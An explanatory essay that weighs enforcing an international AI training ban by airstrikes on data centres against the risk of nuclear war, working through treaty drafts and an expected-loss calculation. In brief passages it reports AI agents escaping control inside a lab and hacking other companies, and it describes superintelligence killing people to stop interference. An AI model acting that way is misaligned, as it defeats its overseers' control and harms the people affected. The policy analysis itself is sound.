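# Whether stopping unsanctioned AI training is worth risking nuclear war

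## The proposal to enforce an AI training ban by force

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to kill everyone want governments to ban the largest AI training projects worldwide, and to bomb the data centres of any state that breaks the ban and will not stop. If that state has nuclear weapons, bombing it could start a nuclear war. Supporters regard unrestrained AI development as the greater danger, so they think the states behind the ban should accept some chance of such a war. Critics reply that this accepts a concrete danger to avoid a speculative one, or that threatening to bomb data centres would make war more likely without lowering the risk from AI. A third group expects rival powers to sabotage each other's AI projects regardless of the moral arguments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured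 AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, gave the argument its present form in a March 2023 magazine article. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, has since included the idea in a draft international agreement.

### Training runs and superintelligence

A modern AI system consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the system performs well. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Four members of MIRI's staff wrote the fullest draft of a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval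 and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Runs of that size need a lot of hardware. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same rate they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer who wants a leading model within months therefore needs a data centre with thousands of specialised chips working together and enough power and cooling to run them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find such places by tracking chip sales, watching electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. The supply chain is narrow, which helps. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most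 advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Training a leading model may not always require a site that agencies can find, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. For this reason, the same draft would also restrict research into better training methods.

The ban targets superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People fear it because developers do not write a system's goals directly and cannot reliably work them out from its parameters after training. A system far more capable than its developers, with goals they did not intend, might kill people to stop them interfering, or as a side effect of pursuing those goals. People who worry about this often have outcomes other than death in mind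 too, so from here on "AI catastrophe" means an outcome in which AI causes either human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

Nobody knows how much computation would produce such a system. The proposal sets its limits in FLOP because, unlike danger, FLOP can be measured before training starts. It also adds a legal presumption that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The coalition would therefore be acting on the breach of a numerical limit, without proof that the particular system would have harmed anyone.

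An unsanctioned training run is one that breaks the ban, even if the state hosting it never signed. A holdout state is one that keeps training, whether it refuses to join the ban or joins and cheats.

### The 2023 article

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's response to an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had not signed the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computation allowed in training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

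He went on to make two claims that readers often confuse. The first is a ranking, which he wanted diplomats to make explicit, that "preventing AI extinction scenarios is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" (a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons). The second is a policy that allied nuclear states should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

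Neither claim implies the other. A person might agree that extinction is far worse than nuclear war and still reject the policy because they think bombing one data centre would delay dangerous AI by a year and almost certainly start a nuclear war. A person might also accept the policy without the ranking, since governments already run small risks of nuclear war for much lesser ends than human survival, such as defending an ally. The policy is also vague on its most important terms. Yudkowsky did not quantify "some risk" or how far the danger from AI would have to fall in return. Moreover, the policy is meant to reduce the risk of large training runs, which are not themselves catastrophes.

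Yudkowsky did not call for nuclear attacks, though he is commonly misread as having done so. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. The headline is a blunt version of his ranking, but his article contains no threat to use nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky replied on 31 March in a note that now accompanies reposted copies of the TIME piece. He wrote that he had meant a conventional strike, that any nuclear weapons would be fired by the other side in retaliation, and that he agreed with the taboo against using them first. But he still meant that the allies should destroy the data centre even if its host is a nuclear power that threatens a nuclear response.

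His example went well beyond accepting "some risk". In it, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs might annihilate humanity, and Russia starts building a large cluster. Yudkowsky argued that the three would not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed even if nuclear retaliation were certain. He offered this partly as a prediction of how governments with that belief would reason, and concluded that the allies should announce their position well in advance so that Russia does not gamble on their backing down. He thought this would hold even if they were wrong about AI. The example also treats the United States and China as partners, whereas VICE had pictured them bombing each other's data centres.

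He conceded that the proposal is extraordinary. Most arms agreements bind only the states that sign them, but here an alliance would threaten to attack a state that had not signed. He cited as precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so that strike did not risk Iraqi nuclear retaliation. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. In a separate note of 30 March, he distinguished the lawful force that backs any law or treaty from unlawful violence. He was proposing action by states and did not present it as a licence for anyone else to use force.

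In the clarification, Yudkowsky wrote of destroying the data centre "preemptively". Strategists usually reserve that term for hitting an enemy who is about to attack, and call an attack meant to stop a danger that may arise later a preventive strike. In most versions of the case, bombing a data centre before it has produced a dangerous system would be preventive.

### From the article to treaty text

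In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters acknowledge that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. A footnote describes even one superintelligence built by a non-signatory as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". This is milder than the 2023 ranking, which put the AI disaster above the nuclear one.

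*Article XII*, "Protective Actions", contains the provisions on force. A party may take these actions on credible evidence that anyone, including a state that never signed, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. The actions must be necessary, proportionate, and a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder measures come first: trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the Security Council. The party may then turn to cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and on what conditions it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

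The drafters justify all this as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and they too call the action "pre-emptive". This stretches Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", because a training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The drafters answer that the scale and speed of the threat may leave no time to wait for an armed attack.

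Any single party may act under *Article XII* without a prior vote, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. The parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to retaliate. But a state that never signed has made no such promise, and its reaction decides whether a strike leads to war. The drafters acknowledge that Protective Actions, by their nature, can escalate from a limited attack into a wider war. They do not discuss nuclear-armed targets, which the article covers only because its wording excludes no state.

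The November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues keeps most of the article's language but changes the institutions. It replaces the new international agency with a coalition led by the United States and China, which are at first the only members of its Executive Council and must agree on any proactive decision. It also mostly replaces "shall" with the present tense, so that milder measures "are" tried first. The council still reviews each use of force, but it no longer reports to a conference of all the parties. Combined with the requirement that both countries agree, this seems to let either one block a finding against its own strike, although the report does not say so explicitly.

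Similar agreements tend to leave the use of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues include the article because they regard deterrence as central to whether the ban would work, and because written conditions may help prevent abuse. Their notes mention "narrowly targeted airstrikes" once diplomacy has failed, even against governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. As precedents they list Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Like the attack on Osirak, these all targeted countries without nuclear weapons.

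In a post about holdout states, MIRI proposes mainly to deny them chips and chipmaking machines, rather than to bomb them. States that carry on would face sanctions, cyber operations and finally the seizure or disabling of their hardware. A state without chips cannot train a leading model in reasonable time, so there is no need to bomb it. The hard case is a state that already has chips. It could be a former member, since the agreement allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice. A departing state would have to help neutralise its large clusters during that year and would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards, but a nuclear power might leave and keep its chips. Another MIRI author, Abecassis, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition.

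MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 is gentler in tone. It reserves cyber and military action for use "in extremis". It lists sanctions and visa bans among the actions that Article XII authorises, whereas in the full text they come before Protective Actions. The full text "authorizes" Protective Actions, but in the summary the agreement acknowledges states' right to carry out narrow operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. The reasoning is that frightened governments may attack such facilities with or without a treaty, so an agreement with inspections and a way of settling disputes gives them something else to try first. This is a different emphasis from telling governments to fear a violation more than a war. However, the summary is informal and does not amend the agreement, which still includes the power to strike a non-party.

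### The choice at issue

No such ban exists as of December 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues repeated in the 2026 conference version of their report that the political will for one is missing. The question is therefore hypothetical, and answering it requires a specific scenario.

Suppose that a coalition including the United States and China has banned large training runs. A nuclear-armed holdout state is conducting one in a data centre whose location the coalition knows. Sanctions and diplomacy have failed, and the holdout has warned that it will answer any attack with nuclear weapons. The coalition must decide whether to destroy the building with conventional weapons, which might prevent an AI catastrophe but might also start a nuclear war, or to let the run continue and accept whatever risk the finished system brings.

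## The comparison written as a calculation

A standard way to choose between two risky options is to pick the one with the lower expected loss. To calculate an option's expected loss, you multiply the badness of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Philosophers and economists more often score how good outcomes are, call the score utility, and pick the option with the higher expected utility, which leads to the same choice.

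The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Suppose staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

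A ranking of outcomes, like the one in Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, can't settle the choice by itself. The calculation also requires estimates of how much worse extinction is than nuclear war and how much each option changes the chance of either.

### The break-even war risk

Take the holdout state's data centre. Let a0 be the probability of an AI catastrophe if the coalition leaves the building alone, and a1 the probability if it bombs it. Let w0 and w1 be the probabilities of nuclear war in the same two cases. LA is the loss from an AI catastrophe and LN the loss from a nuclear war. The unit does not matter so long as it is the same for both. The expected losses are:

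- leaving it alone: a0 × LA + w0 × LN
- striking: a1 × LA + w1 × LN

Striking has the lower expected loss when

(a0 − a1) × LA > (w1 − w0) × LN

The difference a0 − a1 is the AI risk removed, and w1 − w0 is the war risk added, both in percentage points. Dividing by LN gives the most war risk that the strike could add before it did more harm than good in expectation:

break-even war risk = (a0 − a1) × LA / LN

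The value of a0 alone doesn't determine whether a strike is justified, because that also depends on how much the strike would lower the risk. Someone might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 90% but expect another project to build a similar system a few months later, so that bombing this one would only lower the chance to 89%. Someone else might put the chance at 45% but think nearly all of the danger comes from this project, so that a strike would lower it to 5%. The strike lowers the risk by 1 percentage point on the first estimate and by 40 on the second, so the second person has forty times as much reason to strike despite being half as worried about AI.

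The economist Daniel Ellsberg used a similar threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), which compared the Soviet Union's options of launching an all-out nuclear attack and waiting. He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would find the two options equally good. His threshold measures the danger of waiting, whereas the break-even war risk measures the danger of acting. He also showed that judging deterrence by one quantity alone can mislead. Placing vulnerable American missiles in Europe would make a Soviet first strike slightly less attractive, but it would also make being struck first much worse for the Soviets. They would therefore need less evidence of a coming American attack before deciding to attack first.

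### Worked numbers

The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. Each entry is a break-even war risk in percentage points, and for simplicity the AI catastrophe is assumed to be extinction.

| AI risk removed | Extinction as bad as the war | Extinction twice as bad | Extinction 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 40 | 80 | over 100 |
| 10 points | 10 | 20 | over 100 |
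| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.1 points | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 |

If extinction is twice as bad as the war, cutting AI risk by 40 percentage points justifies adding up to 80 points of war risk, but cutting it by 1 point justifies adding only 2. If extinction is 100 times as bad, cutting AI risk by 1 point justifies making war certain, even if it would otherwise never have happened, so it hardly matters how well the strike works.

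The ratio depends heavily on whose lives count. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people. About 8 billion people are alive, so extinction is less than twice as bad as such a war if only present lives matter. Ratios like 100 have to come from counting people not yet born. Some models of AI rivalry use a ratio of one for convenience. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats nuclear war, disempowerment by AI and defeat by a rival state as equally bad. It lists this assumption among the model's most important limitations, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

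In Yudkowsky's example, the allies bomb a Russian cluster even though nuclear retaliation is certain. If extinction is twice as bad as the war, and there would be no war otherwise, the strike must lower the risk of extinction from AI by more than 50 percentage points to be worth it. A much smaller reduction could justify his published policy of running "some risk" of a nuclear exchange, because war would not be certain.

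By this kind of calculation, ordinary military aims almost never justify attacking a nuclear power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the standard condition for a nuclear first strike: the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π) × D) / π, where I is the cost of the attack, π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D the damage if the attempt fails. If I is ignored and the chance of success is one in ten, the prize must be worth at least nine times the damage. Supporters of bombing a data centre claim that stopping unsanctioned AI training is such a prize. The attack they propose would also use conventional weapons and would not try to disarm the holdout, so they have to hope that the holdout will choose not to retaliate.

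### Threatening to strike

The calculation so far assumes that the holdout has already refused to stop. The coalition would announce its policy long before that, hoping never to enforce it. Yudkowsky's later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes treaty enforcement as force that is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

Let c be the chance that the threat alone makes the holdout comply. Suppose a strike has a 20% chance of causing nuclear war, there would be no nuclear war without one, and the coalition always strikes if the holdout defies the threat. The threat then adds (1 − c) × 20 percentage points to the risk of war. That is 2 points if c is 90% and 10 if c is 50%. If c is below 1%, it is nearly 20, about the same risk as striking without warning.

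A threat can therefore pass the test even when the strike itself fails it. Suppose that stopping the run by either means lowers AI risk by 1 point, and that extinction is twice as bad as the war. The break-even increase in war risk is then 2 points. The strike adds 20 points, ten times the break-even level. The threat adds 2 points if c is 90%, which only breaks even, and 1 point if c is 95%, which makes threatening better for the coalition than staying silent.

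But if the holdout defies the threat, the coalition is back to considering a strike whose expected harm is ten times its expected benefit. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a nation with a similar problem. It can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might even end the human race. Kavka argued that forming this intention could be right even though acting on it would be wrong, because the intention affects what others do even if it is never carried out. He also argued that a rational and moral agent could not simply adopt such an intention, because it would know that it had conclusive reasons not to follow through.

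The holdout can do the same calculation. If it concludes that the coalition will back down, c falls and the case for making the threat weakens. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in 1959, lists ways to make a costly threat believable, including binding oneself irrevocably and putting up something to forfeit. A treaty clause is a weak form of binding because the parties can still decline to act. Unlike the retaliation in Kavka's case, which comes too late to stop the original attack, bombing a data centre may still prevent the AI catastrophe. If the strike passes the test by itself, the coalition has no reason to back down and the paradox disappears.

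The value of c also depends on how the holdout sees AI, which may differ greatly from how the coalition sees it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) works out when the leading state would keep to a moratorium that its rival is observing. The leading state must consider catastrophe bad enough, and that threshold is higher if racing seems fairly safe, if it gives a big advantage, or if losing to the rival would be very bad. In the race that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models, the severity of a disaster does not affect the decision to deploy at all. A coalition that fears extinction therefore cannot assume that the same risk will deter a holdout that thinks it is about to win.

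In *We haven’t got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) point out that a threatened action may happen by mistake even if the opponent complies. If a complying holdout faced a 1% chance of a mistaken strike, the threat in the example would add about 0.2 points at c = 90%, on top of the 2 points from defiance. They also explain that a state can scale down a threat that is too large by making the punishment uncertain. If the coalition struck only one defiant holdout in four, the threat would add 0.5 points at c = 90%, but c would probably fall below 90%, and three in four defiant training runs would go ahead.

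### What the inequality leaves out

The simple form counts the two disasters separately, but a nuclear war could change the risk from AI. It might destroy the chip factories and delay superintelligence by decades, and it might also affect who builds superintelligence. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* imagines a war that ruins the economies of Russia and the NATO countries, leaving China dominant as powerful AI arrives and making permanent dictatorship more likely. So a1 has to be an average over peace and war. Suppose bombing brings AI risk down to 10% if peace holds, but a war would push it up to 30% as the survivors rushed to rearm. With a 20% chance of war, a1 is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If the war instead ended AI development for good, a1 would be 8%.

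One strike may not be enough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A coalition facing a smaller holdout might have only one target at first, but the holdout could rebuild. Three strikes, each with an independent 20% chance of starting a nuclear war, carry a combined chance of 49%. The risk might also rise with each strike if the holdout lost patience or became better prepared. Models in which the players respond to each other tend to show worse outcomes than models of a single choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome even in a one-round game between the United States and China, and that repeated rounds and the possibility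 of pre-emptive strikes add to the instability.

Even without a war, a successful strike kills people in and around the building and gives up whatever good the AI would have done. If B stands for these losses, the test becomes (a0 − a1) × LA > (w1 − w0) × LN + B. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney accounts for the benefits by valuing each path at the probability of solving alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) multiplied by the value of the future that would follow. Under this valuation, a delay helps by giving people time to make progress on alignment. If nobody does, the strike only postpones the danger, and a0 − a1 may be close to zero over the long run.

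Nuclear wars and AI catastrophes also vary in severity. LA and LN can stand for averages over large and small disasters, provided that the strike does not change the proportion of large to small ones. If a strike made a small nuclear exchange more likely but not a large one, the extra wars would need a lower LN.

Every probability in this calculation is a guess. Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes can manage with rough estimates, since it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. That works well for cheap precautions but less well here, where the precaution may itself cause a catastrophe. If extinction is twice as bad as the war and a strike could reduce AI risk by anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points, the break-even increase in war risk ranges from 2 to 80 points. A strike that adds 20 points could therefore be much better or much worse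 than not striking. Ellsberg thought crude models were worth having anyway. He called his own "a machine for asking useful questions", and complained that policymakers who dismiss such models as too simple go on to rely on much cruder ones that they never write down.

### Where people disagree

Supporters of the policy generally believe that a0 is high and that an enforced ban would greatly reduce it. Many also expect c to be high, because a state that understood the danger would not want to run the risk either. Critics who call the threat self-defeating think a nuclear power would almost never give in, which puts c near zero. Some add that a threatened state would hide its data centres or train faster. If that made a1 higher than a0, no ratio of losses could justify the threat, because it would increase both risks.

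Hendrycks and colleagues dispute that w0 is zero. If rivals are likely to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, there is some risk of war even without a strike. A strike that leads to war with probability 20% adds only 5 percentage points if w0 is already 15%. But the same sabotage might also stop the dangerous run without the coalition's help, which would lower a0 and leave less AI risk for the strike to remove.

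Arguments about nuclear retaliation concern w1, and arguments about nuclear winter or the worth of future generations concern LA / LN. Other objections do not concern any term in the inequality. Some people may think it wrong to bomb a country for breaking an agreement it never signed, whatever the expected losses. Others doubt that anyone should choose by expected value when the stakes are this high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four problems for the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot be measured against each other, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

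## The case for accepting the risk

The people who make this case think AI catastrophe is what will happen if nobody stops the training, so they do not see themselves as guarding against a remote possibility. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent, and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts them "above 95 percent". From there, the argument for enforcing a ban against a nuclear power is short:

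1. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, it will kill everyone, including the people who built it.
2. A nuclear war would leave survivors, and extinction would not.
3. A ban that exempts nuclear-armed states would fail, because one of them could build superintelligence.
4. Some state may go on training despite sanctions and diplomacy.
5. So the coalition must be willing to destroy that state's data centre, even if the state threatens to answer with nuclear weapons.

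The argument also needs the strike to remove most of the danger. Grant that for the moment.

### Why nobody wins the race

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give MIRI's case for the opening premise. They see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. They expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones. They conclude that if researchers build it with anything like the field's current understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

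A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be useless as a weapon. MIRI's Aaron Scher said in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas such a superintelligence kills its owner along with everyone else. Yudkowsky had the same thing in mind in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* when he asked diplomats to make clear that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool".

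In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Such incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably control their current systems, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. For that to happen, it would also have to want everyone dead or not care whether they live, and be able to kill them, and people would have to fail to correct the problem in time.

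### How many survivors would be enough

Three days after the TIME article appeared, someone on social media asked Yudkowsky how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever a human mind can). Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a hostile 2023 essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes his answer. He wanted enough people to survive, living close enough together, to form a viable reproducing population "with room to spare", and he wanted them to have a sustainable food supply. If so, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post.

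Torres notes that estimates of a viable population range from 150 to 40,000 people, and concludes that Yudkowsky would allow more than 8 billion to die. This fairly describes how he ranks the two disasters. But the ranking alone doesn't commit him to accepting a war that deadly for a small reduction in AI risk, or show that he expects a strike to cause one.

Truthdig's essay also compares the proposal to a thought experiment by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. In it, the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who gave enough weight to future generations might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Torres calls this "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky wants. The two cases differ in some large ways, since the coalition would bomb one known building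 with conventional weapons and would think the danger close to certain.

The lower the probability that AI causes extinction, the more the case for a strike depends on people who do not exist yet. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 5 billion of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only present lives, extinction would be 1.6 times as bad. If a strike would certainly provoke nuclear retaliation, and there would be no war otherwise, it breaks even when it reduces the risk of extinction from AI by 62.5 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 95 per cent, and thinks the strike would bring it below 32.5 per cent, can therefore support the strike without considering future generations. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, even eliminating it would justify the strike only if extinction were more than ten times as bad as the war, which requires counting future people.

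### Why no state can be exempt

If only cautious countries stop training, the others will continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China agreed to stop but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so reaching that frontier would not necessarily lead to disaster.

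Because of these figures, Yudkowsky and Soares want global enforcement. An exemption for nuclear powers would cover some of the countries most able to build advanced AI, and it would give other countries another reason to want nuclear weapons. It would also let any nuclear power leave the ban by threatening retaliation.

### Why they expect little war

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nations would not reject a ban if they understood the danger. A leader who expects superintelligence to kill their own family has no motive to build it, and would want to help stop everyone else. The page gives the example of North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders don't want to die.

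North Korea's example suggests that even reckless governments avoid suicide. But a state can build a nuclear bomb and leave it in storage, whereas building a superintelligence would itself be fatal if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. North Korea also accepted years of sanctions to build something that it thought would protect it, and a government that thought the same about superintelligence might accept them too.

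The same page concedes that a state might be reckless enough to try if its leader thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected value of building AI depends heavily on that belief. If d is the chance that everyone dies, building is worthwhile in expectation only if the prize is worth more than d / (1 − d) times what the leader stands to lose. That multiple is 19 at d = 95%, but only one nineteenth at d = 5%.

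Yudkowsky and Soares rely on deterrence to restrain a leader who disagrees with them about AI. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all say that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, that leader probably won't want to test them. The leader only has to believe that the coalition is frightened enough to act. A clear announcement is meant to keep a state from going ahead because it wrongly expects no response. Yudkowsky and Soares do not promise that deterrence will always work. The page says that saving humanity would justify limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate".

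As evidence that such a regime can last, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points to eighty years of managing nuclear weapons without a large nuclear war, enforced at times by attacks such as the American one on Iran in 2025. It adds that another eighty years might well be long enough to solve the AI problem. The record on proliferation is much less encouraging. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons outside the group of five that the non-proliferation treaty recognises. The world survived these failures because a new nuclear state is not automatically fatal, but by the book's own premise, the first such failure of a ban on superintelligence would end in extinction.

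Scher also acknowledges that governments are far from the necessary belief. They do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and much more money is involved than in some earlier bans. The market for CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol banned to protect the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion. Nvidia's stock was worth $4 trillion at the time of his talk. A company's value is not comparable with a market's size, but Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC market was.

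### Russia and certain retaliation

Yudkowsky tested his own argument hardest with a 2023 example in which Russia has credibly promised nuclear retaliation if the allies bomb a Russian cluster. He expects the allies to bomb it even though they would lose a large part of their populations, because they think they may lose everyone if they leave it alone.

Yudkowsky wants the allies to announce early what they will do, so that Russia doesn't misjudge them. Russia's promise to retaliate would deter a government that feared nuclear war above everything else, but it would do little to deter one that expected to die anyway. If Russia mistakes the second kind of government for the first, it builds the cluster, the allies destroy it, and a war follows that neither side wanted. Russia would have little reason to build a cluster that it knew the allies would destroy.

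He points out that this holds even if the allies are wrong about AI. If the cluster is harmless but the allies think it might kill them, they will still bomb it, and Russia is still better off knowing beforehand. He is right, but this shows only that governments which would bomb the cluster should say so, not that they should be willing to bomb it. If they are wrong about AI, the better remedy is to correct the mistake.

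He also blames the start of both world wars on countries being unclear about what would make them use force. But an announcement prevents miscalculation only if the other side believes it, which makes the Second World War an awkward example. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Germany invaded five months later anyway.

Russia can also publicly promise to act, and if both sides have done so, clarity alone does not settle which of them gives way. So Yudkowsky must also claim that the allies have less to lose from a confrontation. They expect to die if they back down, whereas Russia would lose only a data centre. Given the beliefs in his example, this is a good reason to expect Russia to yield. But it depends on the allies being close to certain that AI would kill them, and most experts who worry about AI are not that certain.

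### If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent

Scher and colleagues offer a weaker premise that many more people could accept. They say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that even this is intolerable. The nuclear industry, among others, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

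The estimates Bensinger and colleagues cite are not all for the same outcome. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 per cent, but a catastrophe need not kill everyone. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI scientist, as saying that 10 per cent would be a reasonable figure for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50 per cent.

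If AI training carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, the comparison with other industries is a strong argument for a ban. When a regulator thinks a reactor is too dangerous, it refuses a licence, and society loses some money and electricity. It would be odd to be so careful about reactors and then let AI companies take that risk.

The comparison is a much weaker argument for bombing a nuclear-armed state. No regulator would close a reactor by a method that had a substantial chance of killing billions of people. A 1 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war is also far more risk than any industry may impose on the public. If the coalition can only bomb or let the training continue, both options are intolerable by the same standard, and it has to compare them some other way.

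Expected deaths are one way to compare the two risks. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, the same as a 16 per cent chance of a war that kills 5 billion. So the weaker premise can justify a strike that removes the entire AI risk and adds less than 16 percentage points of war risk. If the strike removes only a tenth of the AI risk, the limit falls to 1.6 points. With certain retaliation, as in the Russian example, the strike would kill more than six times as many people as it saved in expectation. Russia could work out that the allies would do better to back down.

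Scher and colleagues use the 10 per cent argument mostly to support the treaty. For reluctant countries, they suggest security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, economic sanctions. Their introduction lists the agreement's drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarianism and the loss of America's technological lead. The list doesn't include war over enforcement, although their draft text has a clause authorising force. A reader could accept their whole 10 per cent argument and still want to remove that clause, or limit it to states without nuclear weapons.

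That limit would be a disaster if the risk were 95 per cent, but it might be tolerable at 10 per cent. The table assumes that five projects would go ahead without a ban, and that a ban would stop all but one, in a nuclear-armed country that rejects the ban. It also assumes that each project has the same chance of causing extinction and that the chances are independent.

| Risk from each project | Five projects | One holdout | AI risk removed by the leaky ban |
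|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | nearly 100% | 95% | about 5 points |
| 10% | 41% | 10% | 31 points |

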